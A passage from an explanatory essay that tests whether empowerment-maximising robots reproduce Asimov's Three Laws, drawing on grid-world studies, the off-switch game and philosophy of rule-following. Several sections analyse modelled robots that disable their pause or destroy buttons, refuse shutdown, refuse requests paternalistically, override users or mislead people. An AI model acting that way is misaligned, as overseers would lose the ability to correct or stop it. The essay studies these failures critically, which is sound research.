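In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) compared the two approaches on a grid. A simulated person tries to reach a goal but is hemmed in by blocks too heavy for them to move. An assistant can move the blocks but cannot see the goal. The researchers ran 100 trials with the person starting in a corner and 100 in the centre. The table gives the share of trials in which the person reached the goal, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

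| Assistant | Person in a corner | Person in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal, with every cell a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Raises the person's empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

Goal inference was quicker when it had a short, correct list of possible goals. When it failed, the assistant had put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clues, and neither made progress. An assistant that raised the person's empowerment would have moved the block because it was in the way.

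Du and colleagues then tested the idea on 20 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. An automatic copilot shared the controls but could not see the flags. Each person played 50 rounds with a copilot trained only to land successfully and 50 with one that also received a small bonus for empowerment. True empowerment took too long to calculate, so the researchers instead simulated ten random continuations and measured how widely the final positions varied. People landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the bonus and 17% without it. They reported that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier. They also reported feeling more in control, but that difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions asked.

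When Du and colleagues made the empowerment bonus too large, the copilot overrode the player and kept the craft hovering, whereas a robot under the Second Law would have let the player land. Landing lowers empowerment, even though it is the goal of the game, because a craft that has landed can no longer go anywhere else.

People often want to give up options. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues (2024) mention a couple whose decision to have a child will leave them with fewer choices of holiday. They warn that an assistant must not obstruct such decisions, but their method does not guarantee that the assistant won't.

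Their method measures effective empowerment, which is the influence a person's actions have given how that person actually behaves, instead of the most influence they could have. Clearing the cellar stairs for somebody who never goes down there raises their ordinary empowerment but not their effective empowerment. A neural network estimates effective empowerment by learning how much knowing the person's latest action improves predictions of the future, which makes the method practical in more complicated settings.

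Myers and colleagues tested an empowerment-based assistant in *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes in an awkward kitchen. In the most cramped kitchen, the assistant helped a simulated cook score 91 points, compared with 69 for an assistant that moved at random and 5 for the method of Du and colleagues. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it followed the cook's lead without receiving an order. It waited for the cook to put an onion in a pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. No real people took part, and the simulated cook may have been easier to predict than a person.

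*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. When the next few words are obvious, typing them gives the programmer little influence over the program, so the assistant should write the obvious part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

To train the assistant, the researchers took existing programs and cut each one off at a random point. They then had a language model estimate how likely the following text was, and kept the longest stretch whose probability stayed above a threshold. In the version they tested on people, the threshold was 1/16. If the next four words each have a probability of 0.9, their combined probability is 0.66, so the assistant learns to suggest all four. If the fifth word has a probability of only 0.05, the combined probability falls to 0.03, so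 the suggestion stops after the fourth.

Eighteen people used this assistant and an untrained version of the same model for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which. Fourteen said they would rather use the trained one. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained model's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from it. It also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333, and they were about half as long. People may have preferred it because it interrupted them less, and the study cannot separate this from any benefit of empowerment. However, in tests with a simulated programmer, the method also beat assistants trained to make short suggestions of a fixed or random length.

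Ellis and colleagues describe their estimate of empowerment as rough, and they tested it only on competition-style programming problems. All three studies measured how well a machine helps someone complete a task. None tested whether it would protect a person from injury, which human empowerment would have to do to replace the First Law. Each assistant also had only one person to help. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander to similar grid worlds and found that helping the user reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of those worlds, depending on the conditions.

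## Can obedience and self-protection follow from a single objective?

Salge and Polani use three quantities in place of the Three Laws but suspect that one would be enough. They conjecture that a robot which raised human empowerment over a long enough time horizon would also respond to people and keep itself working, because it could not keep people empowered if it ignored them or broke down. The Second and Third Laws would then be short-term substitutes for a single long-term objective.

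Suppose a woman cannot get out of bed, and her robot can carry out seven different requests. She can make one of them or say nothing, which gives her eight possible results and an empowerment of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the robot ignores her or has broken down, the result is the same whatever she says, and her empowerment is 0. A robot that works to keep her empowerment at 3 bits therefore has a reason both to carry out her requests and to avoid damage.

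The conjecture is nearly true by definition for obedience. Salge and Polani point out that if a person could perceive everything the robot perceives, human empowerment would already include the person's influence on the robot, which transfer empowerment measures separately. They keep the two measures apart so that a designer can give human empowerment more weight.

For self-protection, the conjecture depends on the robot's time horizon. If its battery will run flat in two hours and it looks only one hour ahead, its calculation gives it no reason to recharge. With a longer horizon, the robot would take the flat battery into account, but the computation required rises steeply as the horizon lengthens. Salge and Polani did not simulate such a case.

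A single objective would remove the need to choose weights. The robot could decide how much danger to accept for the woman's sake by comparing her future empowerment with and without the robot. But the same comparison would give it a reason to refuse if she ordered it to switch itself off for good, because obeying would leave her with an empowerment of 0 from then on. Asimov's robot would obey that order unless her safety depended on the robot staying on.

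### Counting the goals a person can reach

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham develop the idea most fully in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). They revised the theory in August 2026 in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They count the goals a person could reach, rather than measuring how much the person's actions affect what that person perceives.

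A goal here is a set of possible states of the world, such as all those in which the person is in the kitchen. The robot does not guess which goal somebody has. For every possible goal *g*, it uses a model of human behaviour to estimate *C*(*g*), the probability that the person would reach the goal if they tried, with a small reduction for each step of delay. The person's power in bits is

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)^ζ, added up over all goals.

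The exponent ζ, the reliability parameter, is greater than 1, so a goal that the person can reach only some of the time counts for less than the probability of reaching it. Heitzig and Potham favour a value of 2.

If a person can choose between two certain results, and delay is ignored, the sum is 1² + 1² = 2 and the person's power is 1 bit. If they must instead choose between two coin tosses with four different results, picking the right coin gives them a ½ chance of getting the result they want. The sum over the four possible goals is then 4 × (½)² = 1, which gives 0 bits, the same as having no choice about a single certain result. Empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues defined it would be 1 bit in both cases, because one can always tell from the result which option the person chose.

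Power can also be negative. If one of four equally likely results happens whatever the person does, the sum is 4 × (¼)² = ¼ and the person's power is −2 bits. A robot that tries to raise this measure therefore has a strong reason to be reliable.

The measure also allows for human mistakes. Heitzig and Potham assume that people choose the wrong option more often when they have more options. If somebody is 7.4 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular wrong one, their power is highest with six options, at 1.09 bits. With 20 options, they would get what they wanted only 28% of the time, and their power would fall to 0.65 bits. Ordinary empowerment, by contrast, rises with every extra option that has a distinct result, so a robot guided by it would offer a person as many as possible.

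### Other people's power

The First Law protects everyone, but a robot that serves one person may leave others worse off. In their experiment with a bystander, Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts of a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. For each layout, they trained two assistants, neither of which had the bystander in its objective. One was trained to raise the user's empowerment three steps ahead, and the other to infer the user's goal and help with it.

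They then compared the bystander's empowerment when the assistant was trained with its empowerment when the assistant acted at random. Each row of the table covers 100 layouts and shows how often the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant.

| What the assistant can do | Raises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
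| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up sitting on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. In another, the bystander began trapped in a corner behind a box, which the assistant left there because moving it would never have helped the user. A robot with the First Law's inaction clause would have had to consider whether the bystander was coming to harm.

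Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander so often because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant already assumed in its calculation that the bystander moved at random, so it had less reason to prevent those movements.

These percentages depend on the comparison with a random assistant, which sometimes frees a trapped bystander by accident. A bystander who does worse than they would with a random assistant may still do no worse than with no assistant.

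In a preliminary test on 110 layouts, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to raise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. An assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts. In those 106, the joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals.

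A plain sum has another weakness, because it treats two people with 3 bits each and two people with 1 and 5 bits as equally well off. Heitzig and Potham combine people's power with a formula that penalises inequality:

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*), added up over all people.

The inequality parameter ξ is greater than 0. If ξ is 1, two people with 3 bits of power each give a sum of ⅛ + ⅛ = ¼ and a score of 2. For people with 1 and 5 bits, the sum is ½ + 1/32 = 0.53 and the score is 0.91. Moving power from the weaker person to the stronger one therefore lowers the score.

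Heitzig and Potham chose the formula partly to protect a person's last choice. Two people with 1 bit of power each together have a score of 0. If the robot takes away one person's only choice, that person alone contributes 1 to the sum, so the score stays below 0 however much power the other person gains.

With ξ = 1, however, this protection fails once a third person can benefit. Three people with 1 bit each score −0.58. If one drops to 0 bits while the other two rise to 3 bits each, the score improves to −0.32. The robot would therefore take away one person's only remaining choice to give the other two eight options each.

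*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proves that the protection holds against any gains to *k* other people with 1 bit each if *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person against a million others would require a ξ of about 20. At that level the score depends almost entirely on whoever has the least power, so a tiny gain for that person outweighs any gain for the rest. Strict priority causes much the same problem with tiny differences in risk.

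The formula also covers a fixed list of people. A person who dies stays on the list with no choices left, so the robot gains nothing from a death. But if a designer let the list grow, every new person would lower the score. For example, adding a second person with 3 bits to a list of one person with 3 bits would lower the total score from 3 to 2. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that large-scale uses would raise questions of population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes with different numbers of people.

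To choose an action, the robot predicts this score at each future moment and combines the results, giving extra weight to the moments when people have least power. It then chooses at random, with better actions more likely. With the setting Heitzig and Potham used in their experiment, an action with a long-term score one bit higher is 32 times as likely. They don't have the robot always take the best-rated action because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and a robot that maximized the measure might ruin those aspects. The drawback is that the robot will occasionally do something it rates as harmful.

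### Following orders

The formula doesn't refer to orders, but Heitzig and Potham expect obedience to arise because people can reach more goals if they know how the robot will react to them. Their example has two buttons and two tasks, A and B. The person wants one of the tasks done, but the robot doesn't know which.

| What the robot does | Chance of A if the person wants A | Chance of B if the person wants B | Person's power |
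|---|---|---|---|
| Does A without waiting | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Waits, but does not reveal what the buttons do | ½ | ½ | −1 bit |
| Commits to doing A for one button and B for the other | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |

The robot therefore does best by telling the person what each button does and committing to respond that way. A spoken command could work the same way. This goes further than transfer empowerment, under which people had to find out for themselves how the robot would react.

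The last row assumes the person always presses the right button. At 90% accuracy, the person's power is log₂(2 × 0.9²) = 0.70 bits. If accuracy falls below about 71%, the person's power becomes negative, and the robot would do better to carry out a task without waiting for instructions. A robot caring for a confused patient might reach this conclusion even though the patient could still have a clear wish.

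The 2025 model also assumes that people expect the worst from a robot that has made no commitment. Heitzig and Potham adopted this assumption to encourage the robot to make commitments, not because it was realistic. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* replaces it with a more general proof. If one perfectly rational person deals with a robot that always takes the best-rated action, the robot never does worse by committing in advance to the plan it would follow anyway.

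This proves that the robot would make its plan known, but not that it would obey any particular order. It would obey only if obedience gave people the most power.

A second result concerns orders that people give by mistake. The robot commits to carrying out an order once the person has given it *k* times in a row. If the orders differ, the person starts again. Suppose the person says the wrong thing 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. The person's chance of getting what they want, adjusted for delay, is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once and 0.958 if it asks twice. The robot therefore asks once. The 2025 paper gave the answer as twice because its formula left out the time taken by the final, successful round.

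In this model, the robot chooses only how often to check. It has no option to refuse, so the result cannot show that it would obey. Heitzig and Potham argue for obedience on the grounds that the person could not reach the goal without it.

They hypothesise, without formal analysis, that the robot would refuse harmful orders. They expect it to withhold anything that people would probably use to hurt themselves, and to be even more reluctant to provide the means of hurting others, because its objective penalises inequality. Asimov wrote the First Law's priority over the Second into the wording of the laws, but here that priority is only a prediction.

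### The pause button and the destroy button

A machine is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* examines this with a robot that has a pause button and a destroy button. The robot can disable either button. In the numerical example, a person has 100 bits of power when the robot is running and 90 when it is paused or destroyed. Each working button adds 1 bit, because it gives the person one more thing to decide.

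Suppose the robot assigns probability *p* to the person pausing it at each step. If it leaves the pause button connected, it gains 1 bit all the time and loses 10 bits for roughly a fraction *p* of the time. It should therefore leave the button connected if *p* is below about one in ten, or near one in eleven by a more exact calculation. Above that limit, it disables the button.

Destruction is permanent, so the robot tolerates a much smaller chance of it than of a pause. Under the paper's approximate formula, a robot with a 5% chance of being paused at each step would leave the destroy button connected only if it expected somebody to press the button less than about once in a thousand steps. In most of the cases Heitzig and Potham consider, the robot disables the destroy button.

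Self-protection does follow from the objective in this model, but it doesn't stay below obedience, where Asimov ranked it. Under his laws, a robot whose owner presses its destroy button should let itself be destroyed unless someone would come to harm. The robot in this model disconnects the button beforehand, merely because people would have fewer options without the robot.

The limit also tightens as the robot becomes more useful. A robot that added 100 bits to a person's power would tolerate being paused for only about one step in a hundred. The calculation relies on the robot's own estimate of its usefulness, so a faulty robot whose estimate was too high would disable the button just when people most needed it.

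Heitzig and Potham suggest that designers could make the robot assume a small, constant risk that it will malfunction and then act at random or even reduce human power. They propose this to stop people from becoming too dependent on the robot. The assumption might also give the robot a reason to leave the buttons connected, but they do not calculate whether it would.

They also predict some unwelcome behaviour. The robot might mislead people about one another if doing so helped them coordinate. It might also gain more power than the people it helps, for example by doing research that only it can understand.

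Heitzig and Potham tested their objective in one small grid world with a robot and a simulated person. A locked door, which only the robot could open, stood between the person and the square they wanted to reach. The robot did not know which square that was. It first learned how the person would move towards each possible goal, then how to raise the person's power. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

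The experiment shows that the objective can lead the robot to take several steps to help without being ordered to. It did not test whether the robot would follow orders, allow itself to be paused or avoid danger. It also involved only one person, so the inequality penalty could not affect the result. *A Fair Objective* reports no new experiment and leaves empirical tests and faster ways to calculate the measure to a companion paper.

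### The off-switch game

A robot can also have a reason to defer to people because it is unsure what they want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2017) analysed this in *The Off-Switch Game*. As Russell recommends, their robot tries to satisfy preferences it is unsure of. When considering an action, it can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

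Suppose the robot believes the action is worth +1 to the person with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. The person knows which value is correct.

- **Acting at once** is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2 on average.
- **Switching itself off** is worth 0.
- **Deferring** is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, because the person allows the action only if it is good.

The robot gains by letting the person control the off switch, although nobody has programmed it to value the switch. If the person always makes the right decision, the gain from deferring is the average of max(*U*, 0) minus the larger of 0 and the average of *U*, where *U* is the value of the action. This gain is never negative.

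The gain from deferring shrinks as the robot learns, and it disappears when the robot is certain whether the action is good, because the person's decision then gives it no new information. Suppose that after a year with the same person, the robot puts the chance that the action is good at 99%. Acting is then worth 0.97 and deferring 0.99, a difference of only 0.02.

Human error can cancel such a small gain. If the person makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, deferring is worth 0.94 and the robot does better to act at once. In the original example, where the robot was much less sure, deferring remains the best choice until the person is wrong about 43% of the time. So the more confident the robot is about what a person wants, the less human error it takes to make acting alone the better choice. This is dangerous if the robot's confidence is mistaken.

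In the off-switch game, the person's decision is evidence about whether the action is a good idea, so the robot has a reason to let itself be stopped even in the middle of useful work. In Heitzig and Potham's pause-button model, the robot learns nothing from a press and counts it as lost time. But their robot never assumes it knows what the person wants, so its reason for keeping the person's options open does not weaken as it gains experience.

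In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham suggest combining the two approaches. The robot would begin by treating all goals alike and gradually give more weight to those the person seemed to have. A designer could adjust how fast it learned and forgot, so that it never became too sure of the person's goals. They do not analyse this version.

The off-switch game covers only part of the Second Law, because the person can veto what the robot proposes but cannot give it a new task. The game also assumes that the person at the switch is the one whose preferences count, so it doesn't settle what the robot should do if an intruder reaches for the switch.

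### Self-preservation as a by-product

Self-protection may be the easiest part to get from a single objective. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a sufficiently capable machine would try to preserve itself whatever its goal, unless its designers took care to prevent this, because it could not pursue the goal once destroyed. A warehouse robot that counts crates, with no rule about its own safety, would still have a reason to avoid falling down the lift shaft if it could plan far enough ahead. It would have the same reason to avoid a worker who came to switch it off.

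Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) gave the argument a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. In a simplified version, a machine can let somebody shut it down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. If its goal assigns values to the four states at random, shutdown is best for a quarter of goals and staying on is best for the rest. With 99 other states to choose from, staying on would be best for 99% of goals.

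Designers do not pick goals at random, and a machine with the goal of being off by midnight would have an incentive to shut down. The theorem also concerns machines that plan perfectly in an idealised world, and a real robot may never predict that shutdown would interfere with its task. Even so, the argument weakens self-protection as evidence that an objective reproduces the laws, because a robot built to count crates might avoid destruction just as a robot that raises its own empowerment does.

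The Third Law's exceptions set it apart. Suppose the crate-counting robot can avoid a worker only by wrecking itself against a shelf. Hitting the worker would block the aisle and prevent an hour of deliveries, while the crash would prevent every delivery it could ever make. Hitting the worker therefore serves its objective better, but Asimov's robot would drive into the shelf.

A robot that raises human power has reason to sacrifice itself for a worker only if people as a whole would lose more from the worker's death than from the loss of the robot. Suppose everyone it serves has 3 bits of power with the robot and 2 without it, and a dead worker counts as having 0. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula with ξ = 1, and counting only the situation afterwards, a robot that serves five people destroys itself to save one of them. With seven people the two options score the same, and with eight or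 more the robot saves itself and lets the worker die. If ξ is 2, the break-even point rises from 7 people to 21.

This trade-off is much harder to accept than Salge and Polani's scratch, because a person dies. The inequality penalty gives a life more weight, but that weight is still finite, so a slight loss of options for enough people will always outweigh it.

A designer who wants self-protection to stay below human safety and orders can restore that ranking. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* describes a version in which human power is a constraint rather than the objective. The robot may take an action only if it expects people's combined power not to fall in the long run, and within that constraint it serves its current user. The designer has thus placed something like the First Law above something like the Second. The constraint may also be impossible to meet. If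 a flood is about to cut off a town, people may lose power whatever the robot does, and then no action would be permitted, not even a rescue.

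## When does behaviour count as obeying a law the machine does not contain?

The program of a robot that maximises human empowerment contains a forward model, a time horizon and a formula, but no rule about harm, orders or self-protection. Salge and Polani nevertheless write that the behaviour their measures produce "can be interpreted as corresponding to the Three Laws in certain, crucial aspects". They do not claim that the robot obeys the laws. A hospital that bought such a robot would need more than this, because its nurses would have to know whether they could rely on the robot to do as the First Law requires.

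The nurses want to know how the robot will behave in the future. Suppose it has so far kept out of patients' way and caught one who was falling. The hospital would like to infer that it will also refuse an order to push somebody down the stairs, although nobody has ever given it such an order. Philosophers have studied the same kind of inference about people who follow the rules of grammar, morality and arithmetic.

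### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, the American philosopher Quine (1970) distinguishes behaviour that merely fits a rule from behaviour that the rule guides. He imagines two systems of English grammar, one old-fashioned and one modern, that allow the same sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first and boys at another from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the speech of every boy, but each guides only the boys who learned from it. Both also fit the speech of native speakers, who learned English without either.

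Quine distinguishes fitting a rule, which is "a matter of true description", from being guided by one, which is "a matter of cause and effect". A falling stone fits the law of falling bodies but is not guided by it. Quine adds that a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it.

A rule guides a machine's behaviour if the machine contains some representation of the rule that helps to cause the behaviour. This is a better test for machines than the ability to state the rule. Weld and Etzioni's softbot could not have stated its rule about files, yet the rule was in its program and stopped it from deleting them, whereas a language model can recite the Three Laws and then break them.

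Quine was suspicious of this kind of middle position. The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers held that native speakers have one particular grammar in mind, even though they cannot state it. Quine asked what evidence could show which of two grammars a speaker had, if both allowed the same sentences. Asking the speaker would not help, because the linguist did not yet know what the question meant. Quine wanted a difference in what speakers were disposed to do in observable circumstances. King writes in *Quine and Chomsky* that Chomsky is generally thought to have answered these objections, but King disagrees.

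Unlike the linguists, engineers can test whether a rule guides behaviour by changing it inside the machine and watching what happens. If someone removes the softbot's constraint and it starts deleting files, the constraint was guiding it. When Kolář replaced the Three Laws in his training prompt with a question about the teachings of Jesus, the results barely changed, so Asimov's wording was probably not guiding his model. A robot that maximises human empowerment contains no law to remove, so the laws can't be guiding it, though they may have guided Salge and Polani when they designed its objective.

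### The honest shopkeeper

Immanuel Kant drew a related distinction between acting in accordance with duty and acting from duty in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can safely buy from him, acts in accordance with duty. But if he is honest only because a good reputation brings in customers, he does not act from duty, and Kant gives his honesty no moral worth. Unlike Quine's native speakers, the shopkeeper knows the rule and could state it, but he does what it requires for a reason other than duty.

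Kant thought that good conduct is unreliable when its motive is something other than duty, which matters to a hospital even if it does not care whether its robot has moral worth. A shopkeeper who is honest only to protect his trade has less reason to be honest with a traveller who will never return and knows nobody in the town. Likewise, a robot that obeys because obedience keeps people's options open has no such reason to obey an order that would reduce them, and someone who has only seen it receive useful orders will not have noticed this.

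### Why a good record fits many rules

Ludwig Wittgenstein described a more general difficulty in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher trains a pupil to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8. The pupil gets it right up to 1,000, but then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists that he is going on in the same way. Everything he wrote up to 1,000 fits both the rule "add 2" and the rule "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that".

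Saul Kripke, another American philosopher, sharpened the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. Her past answers all fit addition, but they also fit an operation that Kripke calls "quaddition", which gives the same result as addition if both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. She now works out 68 + 57 and says 125. A sceptic asks how she knows that she meant addition all along and not quaddition, which would make the right answer 5. Her past answers cannot show which she meant, and the sceptic argues that no other fact about her can either.

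Heitzig and Potham's formula can produce something like quaddition. In the earlier example of a worker in danger, the robot destroys itself to save him if it serves six people or fewer, and saves itself if it serves eight or more. An engineer who tested it only with teams of up to six would see it put a human life above its own existence every time, as Asimov's ranking requires. The results would fit equally well with the First Law and with a rule to save the worker unless the robot serves eight or more people.

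In this case the engineer could find the threshold by studying the formula. Kripke doubted that looking inside a machine could always settle which rule it follows. Real machines jam and wear out, and nobody can call a wrong answer a malfunction without already knowing what the machine was meant to do. A robot's designer can at least state what the robot was meant to do. A neural network is harder to study because training does not produce a short formula an engineer can read.

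Infinitely many rules fit any record of good behaviour, but most describe robots that nobody would build. A tester therefore does not have to refute Kripke's sceptic. The tester needs to think of the rules that a plausible design might produce, such as the one with the threshold, and then find a situation in which those rules and the Three Laws require different actions.

### The case for a generous reading

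Daniel Dennett would have asked how well a rule predicts the robot's behaviour, without looking for the rule inside it. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he discusses how people predict the moves of a chess computer. Hardly anybody could do this from its circuits, so people assume that it wants to win, work out which move would help, and expect it to make that move. Dennett argues that if this method works reliably across many situations, the computer really does have the aim, wherever or however its parts produce it.

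By this standard, a robot puts patients' safety first if nurses can predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. One advantage of the argument is that it treats robots and people alike, since hospitals trust nurses to protect patients even though nobody has found that duty written in a nurse's brain.

Dennett did not think that successfully predicting a thing's behaviour from beliefs and wants is always enough to show that it has them. Suppose someone says a lectern stays where it is because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. The lectern does stay put, but anyone who knows that furniture doesn't move by itself could predict that, so the talk of beliefs and wants adds nothing. The warehouse robot that only counts crates poses a similar problem. "It obeys the First Law" correctly predicts that the robot will stop for a worker in the aisle. "It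 avoids blocking the aisle" predicts this too, and also that it will stop for a fallen pallet.

In a later essay, "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett accepted that a description can be worth using even if it is sometimes wrong. A nurse on a busy ward cannot calculate anyone's empowerment, but it would help her to know that a robot "won't let you fall", provided that the exceptions were rare and she knew what they were.

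### A test for obedience

These arguments suggest four conditions that a robot should meet before anyone says that it obeys the Three Laws:

1. The laws predict what it does in new situations, including ones unlike those in which its designers tried it out.
2. The predictions still hold when two laws require different actions.
3. The robot settles those conflicts in Asimov's order.
4. No rival description of similar length predicts its behaviour better.

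The first condition excludes the pupil who is right only up to 1,000. The second and third are needed because most situations involve no conflict between the laws. A robot that fetches tea when asked could have the laws in any of their six orders. The choice of conflict matters too. The companion in the dungeon game died to save a player's life, but it saved itself first when the player would only be injured. A tester who had seen only the first case would have thought that the companion shared Asimov's ranking.

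The fourth condition prevents easy cases from inflating the result. Suppose a tester tries a robot in 100 situations and compares the Three Laws with a rival description. In 90 of them, both correctly predict the same action. In the other 10, the laws are right twice and the rival eight times. Overall, the laws are right 92% of the time and the rival 98%. Only the 10 situations in which they disagree help the tester choose between them, so it would be better to look for more of those than to add more situations in which they agree.

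The tester should write down the predictions before the test, because "harm" is vague enough that somebody could usually find a reading of the First Law afterwards that fits whatever the robot did.

### Five cases

The table gives predictions for a robot that adds up the empowerment of everyone it can affect and tries to maximise the total. These predictions follow from the formula, not from experiments. A short time horizon means seconds or minutes, and a long one means months or years.

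| Situation | What the laws require | With a short horizon | With a long horizon | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man orders the robot to hurt someone | Refuse | Refuses if the injury would disable the victim at once | Also refuses if it would disable the victim later | Mostly |
| A bystander is in danger | Help, even at the cost of its own existence | Helps if the danger is close enough | Helps, unless people would lose more without the robot | Mostly |
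| Its owner orders it to destroy itself | Obey, if nobody would come to harm | Refuses if it is being useful, otherwise has no preference | Refuses | No |
| Someone asks it to keep them from their own phone or money | Obey | Refuses | Refuses, or does it without being asked | No |
| A patient needs sedation for urgent surgery | Sedate, if the robot compares harms | Refuses | Sedates | With a long horizon |

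The robot refuses a man's order to injure someone so badly that they cannot move. On the open grid, a person can reach 13 cells in two steps. The injury would reduce this to 1, a loss of 3.70 bits of empowerment. Obeying such orders reliably would give the man at most 1 extra bit, because he could choose between two outcomes that he could see. The robot obeys an order to pinch someone, because a pinch does not reduce the victim's empowerment and the man's gain is the only difference. A longer horizon would stop the robot from administering a slow poison, but it would still pinch someone when ordered to.

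**A bystander in danger.** Suppose a woman's foot is caught in a rail and a runaway trolley will hit her in ten seconds. A robot that looks five seconds ahead doesn't detect the danger until the trolley is five seconds away, when it may be too late to stop it. A robot with a longer horizon can act at once. But if stopping the trolley would wreck the robot and enough people depend on the robot, one with a very long horizon lets the trolley hit her, as in the example of the worker.

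A woman who could move but hasn't noticed the trolley is harder to protect. Salge and Polani's formula counts every sequence of actions a person could take, however unlikely, so it includes stepping aside as long as she still could. The robot has a reason to warn or push her only if it separately predicts that she will stay where she is.

Suppose a robot that only trims hedges is ordered to destroy itself. It protects nobody, so the First Law does not apply, and Asimov's robot would obey. A robot that follows the empowerment formula and looks far ahead would refuse, because its owner can do more with a hedge trimmer than without one. If the robot is idle in a shed and looks only a few seconds ahead, its owner's empowerment is the same whether or not it destroys itself, so the formula gives it no reason to obey or refuse.

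A gambler asks the robot to look after his bank card until Monday. The Second Law requires it to agree. Under the formula, taking the card can only remove options, because a gambler who has his card can still decide not to use it. This is true whether the robot looks ahead an evening or ten years, so a longer horizon does not change the answer. For the same reason, a robot with a forty-year horizon would take away a smoker's cigarettes only if it also predicted that he would go on smoking them.

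*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* does include predictions of this kind. It suggests modelling a person's behaviour as a mixture of reasoned choice and habit. If the model predicts that the gambler will lose his savings by Sunday, he is less likely to reach any goal that needs money next month, so the robot may lock the card away. But it would have had the same reason to do so if he had never asked, so it does what the Second Law requires without doing it because of the order. A tester could check this by leaving out the request and seeing whether the robot still locks the card away.

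If the gambler changes his mind on Saturday night and orders the robot to return the card, the Second Law covers both orders, so the laws make no clear prediction. A tester can therefore use only the first request.

**Sedation for surgery.** Sedation reduces a patient's empowerment to 0 while it lasts. Suppose a patient on the grid would be unconscious for two steps, but would die at the eighth step without the operation. The robot's answer depends on how far it looks ahead:

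| Time horizon | Empowerment with the operation | Empowerment without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 0 bits | 3.70 bits |
| 5 steps | 4.64 bits | 5.93 bits |
| 10 steps | 7.18 bits | 0 bits |

With a horizon of five steps, which extends well beyond when the patient wakes up, the robot still refuses to sedate the patient, because without sedation the patient would have two more steps in which to move. It agrees only if its horizon reaches the time of death.

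*A Fair Objective* uses discounting instead of a fixed horizon, so each later moment counts for slightly less than the one before. The discount rate matters just as much as the length of a fixed horizon. Suppose a robot simply added up a patient's power hour by hour, and had to choose between sedating the patient for four hours and letting the patient die in a week. If each hour counted for 1% less than the last, the patient would lose the equivalent of 3.9 hours of present power through sedation and 18.5 through death, so the robot would sedate the patient. If each hour counted for 10% less, the death would count for almost nothing, and the robot would refuse to sedate the patient.

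If the patient is a competent adult who refuses the operation, Asimov's robot would still sedate him, because the First Law outranks his order to stop. A robot that maximises empowerment over a long horizon would do the same. Most doctors would say that both robots were wrong, so a machine can match the laws without behaving well.

### What the five cases show

No horizon makes this robot match the laws in every case. A longer horizon improves its response to slow poison and surgery, but it also gives the robot stronger reasons to refuse its owner's order to destroy itself and, when many people depend on it, to avoid a dangerous rescue.

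The robot's ranking also differs slightly from Asimov's. Except for pinching, it refuses orders to injure people. It will sacrifice itself for a bystander if not too many people depend on it, but it will not destroy itself on its owner's orders. These answers fit the laws better if the Second and Third are swapped. Even then, the laws fail to predict the pinch or the robot's refusal to take the gambler's card. The description "It keeps people's options open" predicts both and is shorter than the Three Laws.

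The robot therefore fails the test for the laws as a set. People can still usually rely on it to prevent disabling injuries that fall within its horizon, which is probably close to what Salge and Polani meant by "certain, crucial aspects". That reliability would not justify telling a nurse that the robot obeys the Second Law.

### Does it matter what is inside?

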